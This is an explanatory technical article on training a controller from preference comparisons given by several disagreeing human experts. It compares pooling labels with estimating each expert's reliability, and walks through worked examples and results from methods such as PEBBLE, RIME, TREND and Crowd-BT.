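# Training one controller from several human experts who disagree, or for several goals, and whether the learner should know who gave each judgement

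## How a controller learns from people's comparisons, and the ways people can disagree

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot or a piece of software from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each step the machine takes, and the machine improves by trial and error until its total score stops rising. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to compute a suitable score from the robot's sensors, and a rough formula often rewards behaviour that collects points without doing the job. Engineers of robot swarms met this problem early and in a harder form, because the behaviour they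 want belongs to the whole group. A person who cannot write the formula can usually still watch two clips and pick the better one, and a program can infer a reward function from many such picks.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of training a controller from people's comparisons to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. Most people now know it as reinforcement learning from human feedback, because of its use in training language models. The basic mathematics assumes one judge. Larger projects use several, because one person cannot supply enough answers or because more than one person has a stake in what the machine does. These judges contradict one another. How the learner should handle the contradictions, and whether it needs to know who gave each judgement, depends first on how the training works.

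### From two clips to a reward

Suppose two people train a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building. Ada runs the post room and wants parcels to arrive quickly. Ben looks after safety and wants the robot to keep well clear of people. Both watch the same two ten-second clips. In the fast clip, the robot crosses the lobby at full speed and passes half a metre from a visitor. In the careful clip, it stops to let the visitor walk by and covers only half the distance. Ada picks the fast clip and Ben picks the careful one.

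A robot's controller, also called its policy, is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Each clip shows a trajectory, which is a recorded stretch of behaviour, and Ada's answer is a preference label. A program uses the labels to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that scores behaviour. The controller then trains to make that score as high as possible. The field calls anyone whose judgements train the controller an "expert", skilled or not, so Ada and Ben are both experts.

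The usual link between labels and reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R_i for the total reward of trajectory i, summed over its steps. Then

P(i preferred to j) = σ(R_i − R_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model gives the fast clip 5 and the careful clip 3, the gap is 2, and the chance that an expert picks the fast clip is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both clips' scores doesn't change it.

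To fit the reward model, the program adjusts it until the labels it has collected come out as probable as possible. It minimises

loss = −Σ [ y log P(i preferred to j) + (1 − y) log P(j preferred to i) ],

with y = 1 when the expert chose i and y = 0 when the expert chose j. At a gap of 2, Ada's label adds 0.13 to the loss and Ben's adds 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(R_i − R_j) − y, which is −0.12 for Ada's label and +0.88 for Ben's, so the improbable label pulls about seven times as hard. With only these two labels to fit, the pulls cancel at a gap of zero. A reward model that has settled there predicts a coin toss, and it would predict the same if neither expert had seen any difference between the clips.

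The randomness in the formula represents imperfect judgement. In Kaufmann and colleagues' derivation, an expert perceives the value of each option with a random disturbance added and picks whichever then looks larger. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. A rationality coefficient β can multiply the gap, giving σ(β(R_i − R_j)). At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the better clip approaches 1. Some noise is useful because a noisy judge's error rate carries information about how much better one clip is, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only which one is better.

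Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the difference is extreme. This lowers the prediction at a gap of 2 from 88% to 84% and caps it at 95%.

### The training loop, and why early errors spread

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) sets out the version of the procedure described below, which later work on several experts has often built on.

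1. Before anybody answers a question, the controller practises without a task, earning reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already met. An untrained controller moves at random, and people find random movement hard to judge.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the stored behaviour and shows them to the expert, who chooses one or marks them as equal.
3. The program adds the answers to its stock of labels and refits the reward model.
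4. Using the new reward model, it rescores everything the controller has done so far.
5. The controller trains on the rescored experience and goes out to collect more.
6. After a fixed number of rounds the program returns to step 2 with new clips.

With 1,400 simulated answers, this loop matched a controller trained on the true reward in three simulated running and walking tasks. Lee and colleagues also trained simulated robots with human answers, using one-second clips and at most an hour of human time. Two hundred answers were enough to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Another two hundred taught a two-legged robot to walk naturally, whereas the benchmark's hand-written reward had produced a top-scoring robot that walked on one leg. Lee and colleagues did the judging themselves, which presumably kept disagreement about the goal out of the experiment.

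The 2017 work used hired contractors. On Atari games, training on their labels often worked only about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run.

An error in the reward model at step 3 changes what the controller does at step 5, and therefore which clips are available at step 2. Suppose Ada answers most of the comparisons in the first session. The reward model comes to reward speed, and the controller learns to rush through the lobby. In the next session, Ben has to choose between two fast passes, one at fifty centimetres and one at forty. He answers honestly, but the recent clips no longer let him compare fast with careful, which is the comparison he cares about. If Ben had gone first, Ada might have had to choose between two clips of a robot waiting.

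This can happen even with a flawless judge. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their simulated labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On the game Pong, the controller sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endlessly repeating rallies. For the Atari games, they also fitted the reward model for a while before the controller began to train on it, to lower the risk of a bad policy that later labels could not undo. Xue, An and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* that contradictory labels add to the instability by making the reward model fluctuate, and that training the controller amplifies the effect.

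The program's choice of clips also matters. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran PEBBLE on a toy task in which a point crosses a square to reach a goal, and plotted the clips that two common selection rules chose. The clips typically came from places the current controller no longer visited, so the answers improved the reward model where it made little difference. Picking only from recent behaviour gave markedly better results, and on locomotion tasks performance fell when a fifth or a half of the questions came from the whole history instead. However, Kaufmann and colleagues cite a comparison in which choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty beat choosing by recency alone. With several experts, choosing by recency has another drawback, because it ties the questions more closely to the behaviour the reward model currently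 scores highly. Ben would not have to judge behaviour the robot has abandoned, but he would not see the careful clip either.

PEBBLE's usual rule picks the pairs of clips for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50/50. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these pairs are the closest in value, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that such pairs are the hardest for a person to judge. Two experts with the same goal will also contradict each other most on these pairs, so the rule may collect more contradictions than the same people would produce on randomly drawn clips. Lee and colleagues nevertheless found that the rule beat random choice on a four-legged walking task and made no difference on easier tasks.

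### Five sources of contradiction

Ben's label may contradict Ada's for at least five reasons. The simplest is that he pressed the wrong key. A random slip doesn't depend on what the clips show, so it is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. If Ben slips on a tenth of the questions, he picks the better clip with probability 0.9σ(gap) + 0.1σ(−gap). That is 80% at a gap of 2, and it stays below 90% however large the gap is.

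Low skill produces a different pattern, in which errors become rarer as the gap between the clips grows. Ben may be new to robots and notice only coarse differences, which corresponds to a small β. With β = 0.5, he picks the better clip 73% of the time when the gap is 2 and 95% of the time when it is 6.

In systematic reversal, an expert tends to choose the clip that scores worse on the reward the designer wants. Ben may have read the instructions as asking which clip needs correcting, or he may be hostile. In either case his β is negative, and at β = −1 and a gap of 2 he picks the worse clip 88% of the time. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that this case should be separated from noise. An expert who answers at random gives the learner no information, while a consistently reversed expert is as informative as a good one once somebody knows to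 reverse the answers. They add that the distinction matters especially in an interactive loop, where a wrong reward also corrupts the data collected later.

Skill can also vary by situation. Ben may judge corridors well but not know what good behaviour at a lift looks like, so that β depends on the pair he is comparing. Kaufmann and colleagues survey some models that allow for this. They also list influences that have little to do with knowledge, such as tiredness, the order of the questions, and the extra weight people give to the beginning and end of what they watch. In one case they cite, a controller learned a behaviour that looked good only from the labellers' camera angle, so agreement among the labellers would not have shown that the behaviour was good.

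Finally, nobody may have made a mistake. Ben may have his own goal, with a reward that scores the careful clip higher, and he may apply it with perfect consistency. The distinction between this case and the others is sometimes unclear. Kaufmann and colleagues report psychological research in which people construct their preferences partly while answering, and in which earlier examples bias later answers. Ben may want more caution over the next few clips because he just watched a near miss, even if he would have wanted less that morning.

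### Several causes, the same two labels

Suppose the designer wants speed, and the designer's reward is 2 higher for the fast clip than for the careful one. Ada judges by that reward with β = 1. The table gives the probability that Ada chooses "fast" and Ben chooses "careful", as in the example, under different assumptions about Ben.

| What is true of Ben | Chance that he picks the careful clip | Chance of both labels |
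|---|---|---|
| Same goal and same skill as Ada | 12% | 10% |
| Slips on a tenth of the questions | 20% | 17% |
| Low skill (β = 0.5) | 27% | 24% |
| Skilled elsewhere, guessing in the lobby (β = 0 here) | 50% | 44% |
| Systematic reversal (β = −1) | 88% | 78% |
| A different goal, by which the careful clip is better by 2 | 88% | 78% |

Two labels can't rule out any of the rows. Even in the top row, where the experts share everything, this contradiction occurs one time in ten. The last two rows give exactly the same result because reversing the designer's reward and holding the opposite reward produce the same expression inside σ. If Ben's goal opposed the designer's on every pair, no number of comparisons could distinguish the two explanations. Real goals overlap, which makes the explanations easier to distinguish. For example, Ben and Ada both dislike a robot that drives into a wall, but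 an expert whose answers were reversed would choose the crash. The table also assumes the designer wants speed. If the designer wanted caution, Ada would be the one with the slip, the low skill or the reversed answers.

Agreement rates from larger projects also don't show whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. Kaufmann and colleagues collect figures from language-model training, where people compare texts instead of trajectories. Researchers in one project agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, as did hired labellers in another project, whom the developers had already screened. Two people would agree that often if they had identical goals but each independently made mistakes on 16% of the comparisons, or if they made no mistakes but wanted different things in 27% of them.

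### How much the learner knows about the speaker

In the simplest setup, the program stores the two clips and the answer, but not who gave it. PEBBLE works this way, and so does the method of Xue and colleagues, even though its labels came from a hundred simulated annotators. Ada's and Ben's labels are then mixed together, and the learner cannot distinguish two people who disagree from one person who keeps changing their mind.

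An anonymous expert index adds a tag to each label. The tag shows, for example, that labels 17 and 52 came from the same expert, but gives no name, job or history. This is enough to look for patterns, such as an expert who contradicts the others everywhere or only at lifts. Hosseini and colleagues need no other information about the experts for their method, which fits one reward model for everybody and a number for each expert.

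That number is an estimated reliability, which measures how closely an expert's labels follow the reward the learner is fitting and assumes there is only one such reward. Without that assumption, the learner can estimate a goal for each expert or group of experts, either a separate reward or a position between speed and caution. The learner infers both reliability and goals from the labels and can mistake one for the other, as the last two rows of the table show. A program that estimates only reliability will treat Ben as a reversed expert, while one that estimates goals can treat him as a cautious one. Some researchers instead give the program each expert's reliability from the start, as in earlier work that Hosseini and colleagues review.

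A declared role comes from a source other than the labels, such as a written record that Ben is responsible for safety in the building. Several people may share a role, so a data set can record roles without distinguishing individuals. The declaration does not show that Ben judges well, or even that he judges by his role when he is tired, but it can give a reason for his label that the comparison does not contain.

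### Simulated experts

A fair comparison of methods requires hundreds or thousands of answers for each of many training runs, and contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds over an average question. With real people there is also no true reward against which to score the finished controller. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulated experts, which are programs that compute preference labels from a known reward and add errors.

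*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program that stands in for a human judge, and later studies have borrowed its design. The program receives two clips and the known reward. If even the better clip scores below a set threshold, the program skips the question, as a person might when neither clip shows anything desirable. If the clips' total rewards differ by less than a second threshold, it answers "equal". Otherwise it draws an answer from the Bradley–Terry model with a chosen β, then flips that answer with probability ε. A further parameter, γ, gives more weight to the end of the clip. With γ = 0.9, a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

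They tested methods against six versions of this program. One, the oracle, always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the others differs from the oracle in one respect: β = 1, a flip rate of 10%, γ = 0.9, skipping, or ties. PEBBLE and a re-implementation of the 2017 method both did fairly well with the oracle, with skipping and with ties. On a four-legged walking task, skips and ties led to better results than perfect answers. Both methods often did badly with β = 1 or with flipped answers, so a single judge who gets 10% of the labels wrong can be enough to spoil the result.

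In terms of the five sources, ε is a rate of random slips and β is a level of skill. None of the six versions is a reversed expert, and all six start from the same reward. The short-sighted one comes nearest to having its own goal, since it consistently ranks clips by a slightly different total. Xue and colleagues later widened the range with a hundred annotators, drawing β from 1, 5 and infinity, ε from values up to 20%, and γ from 0.8 to 1. Hosseini and colleagues added experts with β = −1. In both studies, every simulated expert answers from the same true reward, so the "diverse preferences" are different errors about one goal. To simulate Ada and Ben, a researcher would have to write two reward functions and decide which one to use to score the robot.

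## The view that labels should be pooled without asking who gave them

Pooling means fitting one reward model to all the labels, ignoring which expert gave each one. The practice is still common. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a single reward model as the typical way to learn from large preference data sets, although they object to it.

The case for pooling assumes that the experts want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. Suppose the fast clip really is better by 2, and three people compare it with the careful one: someone with Ada's skill, someone who slips on a tenth of the questions, and a novice with β = 0.5. As before, they pick the fast clip 88%, 80% and 73% of the time. The fast clip wins about 81% of the pooled comparisons, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that share gives a gap of 1.4 instead of 2. The estimate is too small, but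 it ranks the clips correctly, as it would for any mixture of experts who each pick the better clip more often than not. More labels reduce the sampling error, which is about four percentage points on the 81% after a hundred labels, but they don't correct the underestimate.

Pooling also works well when experts come and go. If a hundred experts split 500 questions equally, each answers five. An expert with a 10% error rate gets all five right 59% of the time, and one with a 30% error rate does so 17% of the time, so a perfect record is weak evidence of how reliable an expert is. A method that rates individuals has to start again with every newcomer, which pooling avoids because it needs no record of who they are.

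### A margin of error that changes with every answer

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) designed their model of the judge partly with changing users in mind. The computer shows one behaviour at a time, and the user says whether it beats the best one so far. The computer treats the value of a behaviour as a weighted sum of measured features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights.

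Let z be the margin by which the new behaviour is better, negative if it is worse. When the size of z exceeds a threshold δ, the user always answers correctly. Otherwise, the user prefers the new behaviour with probability (δ + z)/(2δ), which rises linearly from 0% at z = −δ to 50% when the two behaviours are equal and 100% at z = δ.

A fixed threshold has a serious drawback. With δ = 0.5, a wrong answer at a margin of 0.6 is impossible, so if the user gives one anyway, the computer rules out the correct weights for good. Akrour and colleagues therefore let δ vary from answer to answer, with every value between 0 and M equally likely. They accepted that this might slow learning. In return, the model allows for users who change their minds, and for the possibility that one run "might involve several users". Averaging over δ gives, for margins no larger than M,

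P(new behaviour preferred) = 1/2 + (z / 2M)(1 + log(M / |z|)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Take M = 1 and z = 0.25. A quarter of the possible thresholds lie below 0.25, and with those the user is certain to be right. With the others, the user is right about 73% of the time on average. The formula combines the two: 0.5 + 0.125 × (1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.80, or about 80%. At a margin of 0.6 a wrong answer now has a probability of about 5%, so it counts against the correct weights without eliminating them.

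The computer updates its beliefs by multiplying together one such probability for each answer. The product does not depend on who gave the answers or in what order, so a second user can take over halfway through without any adjustment.

The method needed few answers. It took two to balance a pole on a cart, and 30 to reach the target behaviour in a grid-world of 25 squares where half of all moves failed at random. Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, learned to reach a target posture such as a raised hand after 10 answers when the task had 13 possible states, and after 24 when it had 20. Keeping a simulated bicycle upright with a controller that had 210 adjustable weights took 15 answers on average at the low-noise setting, and the results worsened gradually as the noise increased.

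The grid-world experiment also varied the emulated user's noise separately from the noise the computer assumed. The user's actual competence had the largest effect on the result, but the same user made more mistakes when the computer assumed the user was less competent than it really was. Akrour and colleagues' explanation is that a computer that discounts good answers improves slowly, so it keeps showing the user poor behaviours that are hard to tell apart, and the user errs more often on those.

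This finding complicates the remark about several users, because the method uses one M for everybody. If M is large enough to cover the weakest judge, the computer underrates the best one, and may then cause some of the errors it was allowing for. The experiments emulated one user at a fixed noise level, so they don't show how large this effect would be. The claim that the method can handle a succession of users is based on the form of the model.

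### A hundred simulated experts and one reward model

Xue and colleagues did test a crowd, though a simulated one, in 2023. To keep contradictory labels from making the reward model fluctuate, they built it in two stages. An encoder turns each situation and action into a small cloud of points, a Gaussian distribution in what they call a latent space, and a decoder turns a point from that cloud into a reward. The training loss is

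loss = φ × KL(cloud ‖ standard Gaussian) + preference loss.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The standard Gaussian stays fixed throughout training, so it serves as a reference point while the model fits the labels. To give a situation a distinctive reward, the encoder has to move its distribution away from the Gaussian, and the first term penalizes that distance. A pattern that recurs across many labels can presumably outweigh the penalty, but a single odd answer seldom can.

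Xue and colleagues found that they needed a large φ, though researchers would usually keep it small so that the constraint doesn't outweigh the labels. On a simulated running task, the score rose from around 200 at φ = 1 to 400 at φ = 10 and nearly 600 at φ = 100. Under the strong constraint, the rewards fell within a narrower range, and only clearly good behaviour received high values.

They also trained several such models and combined their rewards, giving more weight to models whose clouds lay further from the anchor, because a model whose cloud sits on the anchor has learned nothing specific about the situation. The weights grow exponentially with this distance, called the divergence, so three models with divergences of 3, 2 and 1 would receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. On a walking task, a plain average of the models fluctuated severely during training, while the weighted average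 was much steadier.

Each task had its own hundred simulated experts, each equally likely to answer any given question. On the walking task, PEBBLE scored about 1,000 with a single perfect judge and roughly half that with the hundred imperfect experts. The new method, learning from the same imperfect experts, scored nearly as high as PEBBLE did with the perfect judge. On a four-legged walking task, PEBBLE learned no usable gait from the hundred experts, but the new method came close to the best possible score. It also restored most of the lost performance when a robot arm had to press a button or use a hammer, and some of it on a sweeping task.

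Xue and colleagues then varied the size of the crowd on the running task. With one imperfect expert, both methods fell short of the perfect-judge result. The new method had a clear advantage with ten experts and a larger one with a hundred. A supporter of pooling would expect this, because the peculiarities of many experts partly cancel, while a single expert's affect the whole data set. However, the simulation made cancelling easy, because the experts shared one reward and none was reversed. Xue and colleagues describe their work as separate from research on crowds with different intentions.

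### Removing suspect labels one at a time

Averaging out errors takes many labels. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RIME* that the method of Xue and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many labels as the RIME experiments used. RIME instead looks for individual labels that are probably wrong. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a label is more likely to be a mistake if a partly trained reward model gives it a very low probability.

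The test uses the loss on each label, which is high when the reward model gave the answer a low probability. Suppose that every label RIME accepted at the last update had a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave each answer a probability of at least 90%. If one of those labels were flipped, its loss would be at least 2.35. RIME sets its threshold at that value plus a margin, because a correct label about unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss. The margin is larger at the start of training. RIME trains on labels below the threshold and drops those above it, unless the loss exceeds 6.9, which means the model gave the answer less than one chance in a thousand. It reverses those labels and trains on the reversed versions.

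The filter can work only as well as the reward model it relies on, which is poor at the start of training. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the reward model during the practice phase, before any labels arrive, to imitate the reward for exploring. On the walking task with 30% of labels flipped, the filter scored 741 with this preparation and 457 without it, hardly better than plain PEBBLE's 431.

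The table gives averages over five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs at each. The walking and running scores are total rewards, and the others are percentages of successful attempts.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 692 | 838 |
| Running | 605 | 602 |
| Four-legged walking | 209 | 416 |
| Pressing a button | 50% | 86% |
| Sweeping an object | 19% | 52% |
| Hammering | 26% | 42% |

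Scores varied widely between runs, especially on the last two tasks. RIME still needs more labels when more of them are wrong. With 500 labels on the two-legged walking task, its score fell from 909 at a 10% error rate to 493 at 30%, and doubling the labels raised it to 741.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a small test with real people, which is the most direct evidence here that pooling can work with labels that aren't simulated. They recruited five students with no knowledge of robotics and told them only that a one-legged simulated robot should do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from them, and PEBBLE did far worse. Flipping 40% of labels at random would usually ruin the training, so the students probably erred mostly on pairs that were nearly equal, where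 a wrong answer does little harm. The task also suited pooling, because everybody had the same instruction and a backflip is easy to recognise.

Other methods limit the damage from bad labels without such a filter. Heo, Lee and colleagues introduced MCP ("mixing corrupted preferences") in 2024. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes it as a form of mixup, which creates new training examples by blending old ones. If a blend contains 70% of a comparison labelled 1 and 30% of one labelled 0, its label is 0.7, so a wrong label is diluted by another label. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers within a single fit. They add a penalty for treating a label as an outlier, so only a few labels are treated that way.

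Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) point out in *TREND* that a model can be biased about which labels are wrong, and that training it on the labels it selects reinforces the bias. TREND trains three reward models from different starting points. In each batch, the first model selects the 60% of labels on which its loss is smallest, and the second model trains on them. The second selects for the third, and the third for the first. On the hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the selected labels were correct.

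TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of the task. When Huang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on the button task, PEBBLE failed completely. The exchange between models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. So a large part of the result comes from a source that the designer has already decided to trust, which is a modest departure from the view that nobody needs to ask who gave each label.

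Another TREND experiment replaced the scripted judge with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that can compare images. Gemini got 36% of the labels wrong on a drawer-opening task, but TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. On two other tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and both TREND and the method it was meant to improve on performed poorly. When half the answers to a question with two options are wrong, the pooled labels may carry no information.

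These filters work best when errors are scattered. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested errors that depend on what the clips show, such as particular features of the movement or how similar the two clips are. Existing methods struggled to detect these errors, and the leading noise-robust method's performance dropped significantly in some settings. Hosseini and colleagues have since applied both RIME and MCP to another hard case, a reversed expert.

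A filter meant to remove mistaken labels can also remove honest labels from a minority. If most labels come from the post room, the reward model might come to score the fast clip 4 higher than the careful one. Ben's vote for the careful clip would then have a loss of 4.0, and with a threshold of 2.35, RIME would drop it. If the gap grew to 7, RIME would reverse his vote and train on it as a vote for the fast clip. The loss does not distinguish a mistake from an objection, so the more strongly the model favours speed, the more likely RIME is to discard the labels that could correct it.

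### Averaging probabilities instead of utilities

Even without a filter, pooling can produce a result that looks wrong when judged by the experts' own utilities. Suppose Ben prefers the careful clip by 10, because he thinks a fast pass will eventually injure somebody, while Ada and a colleague each prefer the fast clip by 1.5. If we add the three utilities, the careful clip leads by 10 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 7.

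The reward model is trained on how often each clip wins, not on those numbers. Ben picks the careful clip more than 99.99% of the time, and the other two pick it 18% of the time each, so its pooled share is (100 + 18 + 18)/3, or about 45%. The model fits that share by scoring the fast clip 0.18 higher, and the controller learns to rush through the lobby. Even if Ben preferred the careful clip by 100, the result would barely change, because he already picks it almost every time. But if Ada and her colleague preferred the fast clip by 1 instead of 1.5, they would pick the careful one 27% of the time, its pooled share would rise to 51%, and it would score higher. Pooled labels therefore reflect how strongly people prefer a clip only when their preferences are weak enough that their answers vary.

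Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is unavailable to the reward model, such as the expert's identity. They prove that, whatever the hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks the options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

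This follows from the slope of the loss, which is the predicted probability of a win minus the actual outcome. At the best fit, these differences sum to zero for each clip (apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite), so each clip's predicted wins match its actual wins. Predicted wins increase with a clip's score, so the clip with more actual wins must have the higher score.

The Borda count can rank options differently from the majority, as well as from the average utility. Suppose three experts from the post room and two from safety judge the fast clip, the careful clip and a third clip in which the robot waits at the door until the lobby is empty. They make no mistakes, and the table gives their utilities.

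| Clip | Each post-room expert | Each safety expert | Average utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Careful | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Waiting | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |

The fast clip has by far the highest average utility and beats each of the others by three votes to two. But the careful clip wins the Borda count, because all five experts rank it above waiting. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward can rank options differently from average utility even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. Without the waiting clip, the fast clip would win. So the outcome can depend on whether an option that nobody ranks first is included, and in the training loop a program decides which clips the experts compare.

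The experts can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the post-room staff falsely claim to prefer waiting to careful driving, the points become 6 for fast, 5 for waiting and 4 for careful, so fast driving wins, as the staff wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to reward such misreporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same criticism and describes pooled reward learning as potentially "a hidden social welfare function", a rule for combining people's interests that nobody openly chose.

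Siththaranjan and colleagues show how pooling can harm people, using the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. Their preference is slight, but the information matters a great deal to the minority who need the grant. A chatbot trained on the pooled reward learns to mention the grant less.

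### What supporters of pooling can answer

Part of the reply comes from the same paper. The pooled reward ranks options by their average utility if hidden context adds random noise to each option's value, and the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every option. The distribution must also meet a mild condition, which uniform and bell-shaped noise satisfy. This result covers the case pooling was meant for, in which experts share a goal and misjudge each clip somewhat at random.

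It doesn't cover disturbances that affect only particular options, as Ben's worry affects only fast passes near people. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a simple example with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth its own number to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth double its number to half the judges and nothing to the other half, so its average value is still its number and option 1 is best on average. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 1 level with option 0.45.

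Supporters can also argue that no other way of fitting the same data would reliably do better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the context is hidden, even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank the options by average utility. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result, that pairwise labels cannot identify the mixture of annotators who produced them. This argument supports the Bradley–Terry fit more than it supports pooling, because knowing which expert gave each label could supply some of the missing information.

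A stronger reply is that average utility may be the wrong target. In a Borda count, each expert's contribution for a clip is the share of the other clips that the expert ranks below it. That share can't exceed 1, so no expert can dominate the result by caring, or claiming to care, a hundred times as much as everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Ben's 10 and Ada's 1.5 may also not be on the same scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, an expert with a gap of 10 and β = 1 has the same answer probabilities as one with a gap of 1 and β = 10, so what looks like strong feeling may only be consistent answering, in which case the leading margin of 7 in the example doesn't mean much.

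For those who do want the average utility, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each answer took. It uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence until they have enough to answer, so large differences in value tend to produce quick answers. Ben would choose at once, while Ada and her colleague would hesitate, and the learner could use the delay to estimate how much each choice mattered. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering. If Ada answers quickly because she needs less, the learner will overestimate how strongly she feels, and correcting for that would require knowing which answers were hers.

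## The view that the learner should estimate how far to trust each expert

With an expert index, a program can give Ada's labels more weight if she usually agrees with the rest of the group, even without a record of which answers were right. Like pooling, this approach assumes there is one reward to learn, but it gives some people's labels more weight than others' and may treat a few people's labels as evidence for the opposite answer.

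### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone trained robots from comparisons. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit one of the earliest solutions to Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene, whose 1979 model estimates the true answers and each person's error rate together. For a question with two options, a simple version assumes expert k gives the true answer with probability q_k.

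If the program had the true answers, it could count each expert's mistakes. If it had the error rates, it could work out which answers were most probable. It has neither, so it alternates between the two, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). In outline:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each q_k from how often expert k agrees with the current guesses.
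3. Update the guesses by a weighted vote, in which expert k's vote has weight log(q_k / (1 − q_k)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full procedure keeps a probability for each answer instead of a firm guess, but the logic is the same.

Suppose Ada is right 95% of the time and two trainees are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Ada's vote has a weight of 2.94 and each trainee's has 0.85, so her vote decides the result even when both trainees disagree with her. The weighted vote is therefore right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for a simple majority. An expert who guesses has q_k = 0.5 and a weight of zero. An expert who is right only 5% of the time has a weight of −2.94, so the program counts that vote for the opposite answer.

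In 2013, Chen and colleagues combined this idea with the Bradley–Terry model to rank a fixed list of items. They called the result Crowd-BT. Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, restate its formula, which in the notation used here is

P(expert k prefers i to j) = q_k σ(R_i − R_j) + (1 − q_k) σ(R_j − R_i).

With q_k = 0.9, this is the formula for Ben making a mistake on a tenth of the questions, except that the program now has to learn q_k from the labels. Because the scores are shared, the experts also don't all have to answer the same questions. If Ben is the only person to compare two items, the program can still check his answer against the scores those items got from other comparisons.

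Zhang and Kashima replaced the list of items with a reward network and trained it on clips from recorded Atari games. Their method, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates a reliability for each label instead of each person. The estimate depends on who gave the label, how other people answered the same question, and what the reward model currently predicts. The extra information is useful when each person answers few questions. Their 2,500 simulated annotators answered at most 20 questions each, with an average accuracy of about 70%. Even with an answer key, an estimate of such a person's accuracy from 20 answers would have a standard error of about ten percentage points.

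Deep Crowd-BT had the best final scores on two of the four games and learned faster than pooling or majority voting on all four. Removing the extra information, which leaves plain Crowd-BT, clearly lowered the score on Seaquest but slightly raised it on Breakout.

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) applied EM to a simpler kind of feedback, in which a trainer calls a single action right or wrong. Eight simulated trainers, with accuracies from 20% to 90%, advised a program playing a small version of Pac-Man. The program's estimates of their accuracies converged to the true values, and it did better than a program that assumed every trainer was 80% accurate. In separate runs with a single trainer, one who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80%.

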